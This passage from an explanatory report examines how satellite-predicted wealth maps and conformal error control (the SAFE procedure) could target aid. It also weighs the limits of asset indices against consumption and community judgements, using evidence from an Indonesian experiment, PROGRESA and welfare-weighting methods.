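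The table shows their test with a line of 20 IWI and a limit of 5% for each kind of error. The published error rates imply that about 35% of the neighbourhoods were below the line.

| Method | Poor neighbourhoods classified as "above" | Other neighbourhoods classified as "below" | Share of neighbourhoods decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point predictions | 20.1% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Network's own intervals | 2.7% | 0.4% | 46.5% |
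| Ordinary conformal intervals | 0.9% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| **Conformalized thresholding** | **5.0%** | **5.0%** | **69.3%** |

An agency that relied on point predictions would leave out a fifth of poor neighbourhoods. The new rule would reduce that to a twentieth, but would leave 31% of all neighbourhoods unclassified. The network's own intervals also stayed within both limits, though they are not guaranteed to do so elsewhere.

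The rule misclassifies 5% of all neighbourhoods, which is about 7% of those it decides. A "below" result is also less reliable where poverty is rarer. In a region where only 5% of neighbourhoods are poor, misclassifying 5% of the rest would produce nearly as many false "below" results as there are poor neighbourhoods.

Other researchers have measured exclusion error without controlling it in advance. In Sri Lanka, Algama and colleagues used phone and satellite data to identify the poorest quarter of small divisions in districts left out of training. They found 83% of these divisions, compared with 45% using night lights, so the exclusion error was 17%. An agency that considered 17% too high would have to serve more divisions, and the test does not identify where a survey would help most.

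### Screen out, pay directly or survey first

Pettersson and colleagues turned the thresholding rule into a procedure for distributing aid, called SAFE (Screen And Follow up with Error control). The agency first sets the largest share of eligible neighbourhoods it is willing to leave out. It then excludes neighbourhoods classified as "above", pays those classified as "below" without a visit, and sends surveyors to the rest. The agency pays a surveyed neighbourhood if its measured wealth is below the line.

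The procedure also has to determine how certain the model must be before the agency pays without a survey. SAFE tries error limits from 0 to 100% in steps of one percentage point, uses the calibration set to estimate how many neighbourhoods the agency would survey and pay under each, and chooses the limit that gives the largest value of

payment per neighbourhood = (budget − cost of surveys) / number of neighbourhoods paid.

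In an invented example, a country has 1,000 neighbourhoods, of which 250 are eligible for aid. A survey costs $100 per neighbourhood, the budget is $100,000, and the agency accepts an exclusion error of 5%. SAFE screens out 500 neighbourhoods, including 12 eligible ones. It pays 150 without a survey, of which 120 are eligible, and surveys the other 350, of which 118 are eligible. The other strategies in the table leave out 5% of neighbourhoods at random, so that their exclusion error is about the same as SAFE's.

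| Strategy | Neighbourhoods surveyed | Left for payments | Neighbourhoods paid | Payment to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone | 0 | $100,000 | 950 | $105 |
| Survey everyone | 950 | $5,000 | 238 | $21 |
| **SAFE** | **350** | **$65,000** | **268** | **$243** |
| Perfect knowledge | 0 | $100,000 | 238 | $420 |

A survey is worth its cost if

chance that the neighbourhood is ineligible × payment > cost of the survey.

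If the payment is $243 and a survey costs $100, surveying a neighbourhood first saves money only when the chance that the survey will rule out the payment is above 41%. Otherwise, paying the neighbourhood directly is cheaper.

Pettersson and colleagues simulated SAFE in 17 African countries that had DHS surveys completed after 2020. They predicted each country's wealth with a model trained only on other countries and counted the poorest quarter of surveyed neighbourhoods as eligible. On average, SAFE delivered more aid per eligible recipient than paying everyone, surveying everyone or using ordinary conformal intervals, at every permitted exclusion error from 0 to 30%. They plotted these results without giving exact figures, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

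Maps of SAFE's decisions show that it assigns direct payments mostly to poor rural areas and no aid to dense city centres. It assigns surveys to many smaller cities, the outskirts of large ones, and thinly populated parts of south-eastern Nigeria, a relatively wealthy region.

### How expensive are surveys?

The simulation makes surveying everyone look worse than it would in many real programmes. It sets the budget equal to the cost of surveying every neighbourhood, so if the agency is not allowed to exclude anyone, this strategy spends the whole budget on surveys and leaves nothing for aid. If the invented country's budget were $10 million, surveying everyone would use 1% of it and exclude nobody, so SAFE could offer almost no improvement.

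Larger budgets of this kind seem realistic. In *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026) put the cost of an eligibility questionnaire at $7.93 per household, the median of four African surveys. They simulated a programme that would reduce extreme poverty in Togo to 1% of the population. In the simulation, using questionnaires instead of satellite data to set payments cost $16 million more but saved $272 million in payments.

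Pettersson and colleagues cite an earlier version of this study as evidence that identifying eligible people costs about as much as the total poverty gap. The 2026 version finds that reducing poverty would cost four times the resulting reduction in the poverty gap. The excess comes from paying people without knowing exactly how poor they are, and better survey data would reduce it, so the 2026 version does not support using the earlier claim to argue for spending less on surveys. SAFE is more useful when interviewers would take too long to reach everyone or when payments are small, as in the Bangladeshi comparison, where cheap phone records were better only at low budgets.

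### What the guarantee covers

The limit on exclusion error holds on average across neighbourhoods, so one group can bear most of the errors. If 80% of eligible neighbourhoods are rural and 20% urban, exclusion errors of 3% in rural neighbourhoods and 13% in urban ones average 5%. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) tested intervals for satellite wealth estimates in urban and rural Africa. Intervals calibrated only on rural areas too often missed the measured value in urban ones, and vice versa. Simply combining the two sets of intervals made them wider than necessary, while a method designed to protect the worse-off group kept them narrower.

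An agency can also calibrate each group separately, but a limit of 5% then requires at least 19 surveyed poor neighbourhoods per group. If a quarter of neighbourhoods are poor, the agency would need to survey nearly 80 per group.

The guarantee also holds on average across possible calibration surveys, but an agency has only one. In the example with 19 poor neighbourhoods and a 10% limit, the exclusion error would exceed 20% about one time in twelve because of which neighbourhoods happened to be surveyed. With 199 poor neighbourhoods, it would usually be within about 4 percentage points of 10%.

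A more serious problem arises if the calibration neighbourhoods differ from those where the agency works. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports that a satellite model's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with measured wealth in new places within the training countries and 0.83 in ten other African countries. If wealth varies equally in both groups of countries and the errors follow a bell curve, errors are 12% larger in the new countries, and 90% intervals from the training countries would contain the true value there about 86% of the time. If the model also overestimates wealth throughout a country, the intervals could contain the true value much less often.

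*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) corrects for some of these differences by giving more weight to calibration places that resemble the new ones. This weighting reduces the effective sample size. If 10 of 100 calibration neighbourhoods have a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 0.5, the full set is equivalent to only about 33 equally weighted neighbourhoods. In the paper's tests, methods that ignored such differences exceeded the permitted risk too often. One of them became worse with more calibration data, because the extra data reduced its uncertainty about the wrong population.

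Weighting cannot help if places that look alike have different levels of wealth in the two countries. Researchers can discover this only by measuring wealth in the new country, so Pettersson and colleagues recommend a small, recent calibration survey wherever an agency uses the method, repeated as conditions change. SAFE's formula does not subtract the cost of this survey. Refugee camps and other places that have not been surveyed have no calibration data. Pettersson and colleagues describe the intervals on their 2021 map of Africa as purely descriptive because older DHS clusters with displaced coordinates are not a random sample of the places on the map.

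In *Increasing the confidence of predictive uncertainty*, Kakooei and Daoud used uncertainty earlier, to choose which countries to train on when the country of interest has too few labels. This may reduce errors, but it does not guarantee coverage.

SAFE also assumes that surveys identify eligible neighbourhoods correctly. An average over 25 households with a standard deviation of 10 has a margin of error of about 4 points, so surveyors would misclassify some neighbourhoods near the eligibility line. And the limit applies only to poverty as measured by assets. Algama and colleagues compared an asset index with official estimates of consumption poverty in Sri Lanka and found that only 17 of the 25 poorest divisions by consumption were also among the 25 poorest by assets, so choosing the 25 poorest by assets would have missed the other eight even if the asset index had been predicted perfectly.

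### Varying the payment instead

In SAFE, a neighbourhood is either eligible or not. If the eligibility line is 20 IWI, leaving out a neighbourhood at 5 counts as the same error as leaving out one at 19, and money paid to a neighbourhood at 21 counts as wasted. Pettersson and colleagues acknowledge that paying a neighbourhood just above the line may do more good than spending the money on another survey.

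Sahoo and colleagues vary the payment instead. For each household, they estimate a low percentile of consumption from its observable traits and pay the difference between that value and the poverty line. Suppose the line is $2.15 a day, and two households both have a median estimate of $2.40. If the 10th percentile is $2.00 for one and $1.30 for the other, they receive $0.15 and $0.85 a day. Each then has a 10% chance of remaining below the line. The household with the less certain estimate gets more money, whereas under SAFE, a surveyor would visit it.

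Across 34 countries with 76% of the world's extremely poor people, reducing poverty to 1% would cost 39% more if every selected household received the same amount than if the amount varied. In Togo, varying payments according to satellite data alone cost 24% less than paying everyone the same amount, but 18% more than using questionnaires. The satellite result may be slightly too favourable, because Sahoo and colleagues tried seven sets of image features before choosing one. They also had the exact locations of the surveyed households, which the DHS does not publish.

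## Does the predicted index measure what communities mean by welfare?

In the Sri Lankan comparison, even a perfect prediction of the asset index would have missed eight of the 25 divisions with the most consumption poverty, because the survey index does not fully reflect how people live. Better models and sharper images would not fix this, since they only bring the prediction closer to the survey index.

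If those errors are unrelated to whatever the index leaves out, the correlations multiply:

correlation(prediction, welfare) = correlation(prediction, index) × correlation(index, welfare).

If a model has an R² of 0.75, its predictions have a correlation of about 0.87 with the index. If the index had a correlation of 0.60 with consumption, the predictions' correlation with consumption would be 0.52. Predicting the index perfectly would raise that correlation only to 0.60.

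### Agreement between assets and consumption

In *Assessing asset indices*, Filmer and Scott compared several asset indices with spending per person. The choice of measure made little difference to conclusions about inequality in schooling, health care use, fertility or child mortality. But it did affect which households ranked as poorest, which aid agencies need to know.

Filmer and Scott found the least agreement between asset scores and consumption per person where food dominates spending. A family can share a roof and a radio, but it has to divide its food. Suppose two households have identical homes and possessions and each consumes $12 a day. One has three members, who get $4 each, and the other has six, who get $2 each. Their asset scores are the same, although consumption per person is twice as high in the smaller household. Some statisticians divide by the square root of household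 size instead, because large households save by sharing. This gives $6.93 and $4.90, a much smaller gap. Filmer and Scott report that this adjustment reconciles the two measures somewhat, but *Issues in the construction of wealth indices* (2008) found the same level of agreement whichever adjustment it applied.

Poor families generally spend much of their money on food, which an asset index doesn't count, so the index is probably least reliable among the people aid is meant for. A doctoral thesis, *The wealth index as a measure of socio-economic position*, also found that the index agreed less closely with consumption in rural areas. Changing the weights or lengthening the list of possessions did not improve the agreement.

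Some of the disagreement comes from consumption surveys, which have their own errors and may record a family's spending in an unusual week. *The DHS Wealth Index* (Rutstein, 2008) cites two earlier comparisons that concluded the index represents long-term economic status better than spending does.

### Herds, land and urban bias

The DHS built its original index from questions it already asked for other reasons. Interviewers recorded floors, toilets and water sources, for example, because these affect diarrhoea. Many of the other items require electricity or piped water, which governments supply mainly in towns. The original index left out land and herds, the main stores of wealth in the countryside.

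The index barely separates poor households from each other. In Zambia's 2007 survey, the second-poorest fifth of the population had scores between −0.87 and −0.73, a range of about 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 1.37 for the second-richest fifth. A model trained on these scores gets almost no information about differences among the poor, however good its images are.

The IWI also has no item for land or livestock. Under the formula in the first section, a hypothetical herding family with a phone, a radio, borehole water, an earth floor, an open pit latrine and one sleeping room scores 15.3. Its score is the same whether it owns 40 cattle or has lost them all in a drought.

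By 2008 the DHS had added questions about land and farm animals, but Rutstein reports that its index did not use the size of landholdings or herds, because these generally do not apply in towns. The same possession can also mean opposite things. Owning chickens may be a sign of wealth in a village and of poverty in a city. He therefore proposed separate urban and rural indices, each with its own items, and converted both to the national scale by regression. For Bolivia's 2003 survey, the conversions were

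national score = 0.609 + 0.761 × urban score,

national score = −0.933 + 0.551 × rural score.

A rural household one standard deviation above the rural average scores −0.38, which is lower than the −0.15 scored by an urban household one standard deviation below the urban average.

The combined index was almost the same as the old one, with an R² of 0.98 in Bolivia and 0.95 in Zambia. This agreement doesn't show that the urban bias was harmless, because the regression keeps the average rural household exactly where the old index put it. If the old index undervalued rural households as a group, the new one undervalues them just as much. The new index can only improve how households are ranked within each group.

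### Debt, health and safety

Wealth is what a household owns minus what it owes, but the index counts only possessions and services. A family that bought its motorcycle on credit scores the same as one that has paid for it. Rutstein also mentions that the index leaves out the ability to borrow from friends and relatives in an emergency, which is hard to define and measure. Nor does the index cover illness, violence, or whether some members of a household, such as a daughter-in-law, eat less than the others.

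Satellite models are unlikely to fill these gaps. The review *Using satellite imagery to understand and promote sustainable development* (2020) found that satellite data explained more than half of the variation in asset wealth in every study it compared, and often more than 75%. Results for health are much worse. For instance, the maps of the Human Development Index captured almost none of the differences in life expectancy within countries. *A Satellite Imagery Dataset for Long-Term Sustainable Development in United States Cities* (2023) predicted health and education with low precision and found few other studies that had tried. Its health measure was the share of people without insurance, which is only loosely related to how healthy people are.

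Researchers can also reuse an asset model to predict other outcomes, as *On monitoring development indicators using high resolution satellite images* did for several social and health measures. But features chosen to predict assets mainly capture the variation in health that correlates with asset ownership.

### How Indonesian villagers ranked each other

The most detailed evidence in this report on what people themselves count as poverty comes from an experiment in 640 Indonesian neighbourhoods with an average of 54 households. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, randomly assigned each neighbourhood one of three methods for choosing who would receive a single payment of about $3. In 209 neighbourhoods, government interviewers applied a proxy means test with 49 indicators. In 214, residents met, discussed what distinguishes rich households from poor ones, and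 ranked all households from richest to poorest. The other 217 used a hybrid, in which residents ranked the households and interviewers then applied the means test to those ranked poorest.

The researchers had measured consumption beforehand. Against a poverty line of about $2 a day, the proxy means test misclassified 30% of households and the other two methods about 33%. The difference was only marginally significant, and most of the additional errors involved households near the line. The meetings may have been slightly better at finding the very poor, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

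The researchers assessed each method against local judgements of welfare as well as consumption. Before the experiment, eight households in each neighbourhood had privately ranked one another, the neighbourhood head had ranked the same households, and each household had placed itself on a six-step ladder from poorest to richest. The table shows how closely each method's ranking matched these judgements.

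| Rank correlation with | Proxy means test | Community meeting | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Neighbourhood head's ranking | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Households' view of themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The meetings' results agreed slightly less with consumption but much more with what residents thought, including what poor people thought of their own position.

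Alatas and colleagues found that neighbours' rankings contained information about consumption that the proxy means test lacked, which suggests that residents were not simply bad at judging it. The rankings also departed from consumption in consistent ways. Among households with equal consumption per person, neighbours placed widows about 10 percentile points lower, and households with a disabled or seriously ill member about 4 points lower. They placed relatives of local leaders 9 points higher, perhaps because such families can count on help in a bad year. They also ranked larger households as better off, which makes sense if those households save by sharing.

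Alatas and colleagues conclude that residents were mostly judging a household's ability to earn and withstand shocks, rather than misjudging its consumption. The evidence is good but not conclusive. For example, residents also ranked people with little schooling lower, and they may just have given too much weight to an easily visible sign of poverty. The rankings made at the meetings also kept the adjustment for widows but dropped those for illness and disability, so a public ranking doesn't fully reflect what neighbours think in private.

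Residents were more satisfied with community ranking meetings than with the proxy means test. Where the meetings were used, 94% of neighbourhood heads considered the method appropriate, compared with 57% where the test was used. Complaint boxes contained an average of 0.6 complaints with the meetings and 1.7 with the test, and residents wanted to add and remove fewer households after the meetings. People were just as satisfied where only a few leaders attended, so taking part was not the reason. They may have preferred the list itself, or liked knowing that local people had drawn it up.

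Such acceptance has practical value. More than 2,000 village officials had refused to take part in Indonesia's national cash programme because of anger over its beneficiary lists.

### Elites, fatigue and other weaknesses

Development workers call this kind of exercise participatory wealth ranking. A common worry is elite capture, in which local leaders steer money to friends and relatives. Alatas and colleagues tested for it by restricting half of the meetings to at most seven people chosen by the neighbourhood head. These meetings had the same error rate as open ones. Leaders and their relatives were about 7 percentage points less likely to be selected under community ranking than under the proxy means test.

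This is reassuring, but it was a one-time payment of about $3. A leader has far more reason to interfere with a list that determines who gets $20 a month for years. Alatas and colleagues acknowledge that people might learn to manipulate the meetings over time, as they have with some proxy means tests.

Fatigue was a more visible problem. Meetings averaged 1.7 hours, and the researchers randomised the order in which residents considered households. The error rate was about 6 percentage points higher for the last household than for the first, though this estimate is imprecise. Households considered late were also more likely to end up on the list. Smaller groups or shorter lists would probably help.

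Holding meetings in the afternoon raised the share of households represented by women by 10 percentage points, to about half, but did not change the results, although who attends can matter elsewhere. Community ranking also cost less than the proxy means test, at $65 per village compared with $146. Including the value of residents' time, the costs were $110 and $153.

The accuracy loss is sometimes larger. In the Bangladeshi comparison, a community ranking found half as many of the poorest households as a proxy means test did.

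### How a welfare function sets priorities

Error rates treat every mistake as equally bad. Economists instead use a social welfare function, which gives a score to each possible outcome:

welfare = Σ *w*ᵢ × *u*(*c*ᵢ).

Here *c*ᵢ is what person *i* consumes, *u* is the utility of that consumption, and *w*ᵢ is a welfare weight, which sets how much the person's utility counts. The logarithm is a common choice for *u*. Like the formula in the Togolese comparison, it rises more slowly as consumption grows, but it favours the poorest less strongly.

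Suppose a programme pays $0.50 a day, the poverty line is $3, and all weights are 1. In each row of the table, the payment goes to someone who lives on $3.20 a day rather than to a poor person.

| Person left out lives on | Utility that person would have gained | Utility gained by the person paid instead | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.80 | 0.164 | 0.145 | 0.019 |
| $1.00 | 0.405 | 0.145 | 0.260 |

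Both rows count as one exclusion error and one inclusion error, but leaving out the very poor person does about 14 times as much harm. A map that makes ten of the less harmful errors therefore does less harm than a map that makes one of the more harmful errors.

The same reasoning changes the Indonesian result. Alatas and colleagues found that an extra dollar would have brought recipients about the same average utility under all three methods, because the meetings' additional errors were mostly near the poverty line. This finding held for several utility curves.

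A welfare function is hard to apply to a predicted asset index because the index has no natural unit. A family with an IWI of 20 doesn't have twice as much of anything as a family at 10, so the logarithm of the index has no clear meaning. An agency would first have to convert the index into consumption using a survey that measured both, and the relationship between the two seems to be weakest in poor rural areas.

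Researchers who never write down a welfare function still make a choice about whose welfare counts. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) argues that maximising an unweighted average, such as accuracy, amounts to taking a position on how value should be distributed. Training a model on squared error gives a 5-point error about a rich suburb the same weight as a 5-point error about a destitute village, although an aid programme would presumably care more about the village.

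### Inferring values from an allocation

A programme may put a group first because its members benefit more or because officials value them more. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, developed a way to separate the two. They first estimate how much each kind of household gains, then look for the weights that best explain the order in which the programme ranks households. In simplified form,

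priority = *w* × (*a* + Σ *b*ⱼ × effect on outcome *j*),

where *a* is the value of the payment regardless of its effects and *b*ⱼ is the value placed on an outcome such as health.

For example, suppose *a* is zero and a programme gives two families equal priority. If the payment brings the first family three units of benefit and the second family one unit, the programme must be giving the first family a third of the weight it gives the second.

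Björkegren and colleagues applied this to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor families about $20 a month. The government started it in 320 randomly chosen villages and extended it to another 186 later, so the researchers could estimate its effects on different kinds of households. PROGRESA's poverty score gave indigenous households much higher priority than other households with similar income, size and education. But the programme also raised indigenous households' consumption more. Once the researchers accounted for this, the ranking was consistent with placing about 17% less weight on indigenous households. Weighting all households equally would have moved them even further up the list.

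The researchers also asked 429 Mexican residents in 2023 how they would set priorities. They gave indigenous households slightly more weight than others, and they valued improvements in children's health more than the programme's ranking implied. The choice of outcome can matter as much as the choice of people; for example, a programme with school attendance as its only goal would have favoured smaller and richer households.

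The main result, however, depends on the researchers' assumptions. When they assumed that utility rises linearly with consumption, the weight for indigenous households became positive. They also had to assume that some characteristics, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 in a household, affect how much the household benefits but not how much officials value it. The inferred weights may not reflect anyone's intentions, because officials may not have known who would benefit most.

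This last limitation makes the method relevant to aid based on satellite maps. If a model overestimates the wealth of herding districts, the resulting list of aid recipients may look as if the agency gave herders a low weight, although nobody decided to. An agency that knew roughly how much different groups gain from a payment could check a proposed list for such weights before paying anyone.

### Who should define the index?

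The Indonesian results strongly support giving communities a say. Residents know about widowhood, illness and family support, which images and lists of possessions don't show, and they are more likely to accept a list of beneficiaries that reflects their own idea of poverty. Herders could insist that cattle count towards welfare. It also seems odd to let whoever chose the survey questions define poverty when the public pays for a programme or lives with its results.

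The main objection to a local definition of welfare is that it cannot be used to compare places. The poorest household in a rich village may be better off than most households in a poor one. In Indonesia, the researchers fixed the number of recipients in each neighbourhood in advance, because the community rankings gave no information about absolute poverty. If the proxy means test had been used to select recipients across neighbourhoods, its advantage in accuracy would have doubled, from 3 percentage points to 6. Rutstein makes a similar argument for a national index. With separate urban and rural rankings, a government could move money from villages with a high rural ranking to city districts with a low urban ranking, even though those districts are richer than any of the villages.

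Asking people to rate their own welfare doesn't avoid the problem, because they use different standards. Someone whose neighbours all have electricity may feel poor with possessions that would make them feel comfortable elsewhere. Health researchers correct for this with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of invented people that every respondent rates along with themselves. If one village puts the same described family on step 2 of a welfare ladder and another puts it on step 4, researchers can adjust the two villages' self-ratings for the difference. This could work for poverty too, but it requires interviews in every village.

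The two positions mostly concern different decisions, so they are easier to reconcile than they seem. A programme can use a common index to divide its budget between villages, then let residents choose the recipients within each one. The Indonesian experiment worked this way, and the approach suits satellite maps, which cannot distinguish neighbours. A fixed quota also removes a village's incentive to exaggerate its overall poverty. The order of the steps seems to matter, because the hybrid method, which used a formula to override residents' choices, was less accurate than the proxy means test and less popular than the meetings. Alatas and colleagues suggest the reverse order, using a formula to make the list and then letting residents add very poor households that it missed.

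This division of labour still gives herding villages too small a quota if the common index ignores cattle. Communities therefore also need some influence over the common index, such as a say in which possessions it includes. With Rutstein's method, different places can use different items on one scale, provided that the conversion relies on something better than the old index, such as measured consumption.

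Communities also need a way to contest the result. PROGRESA presented its lists at village meetings, and a small number of households changed status. In Indonesia, staff posted the lists at food stalls and mosques with a box for complaints, but the complaints were used to measure satisfaction rather than to correct the list. A family can challenge a proxy means test by pointing out that its floor is earth, not cement as recorded. A neural network's features contain no such entry for the family to correct, and a village can't show that its estimate is wrong without a measurement of its own. The most practical appeal is probably a survey visit on request, paid for by the agency. The survey would have to ask about land, animals, debt and illness, because repeating only the standard asset questions could correct errors in the model's prediction but wouldn't capture what the index leaves out.
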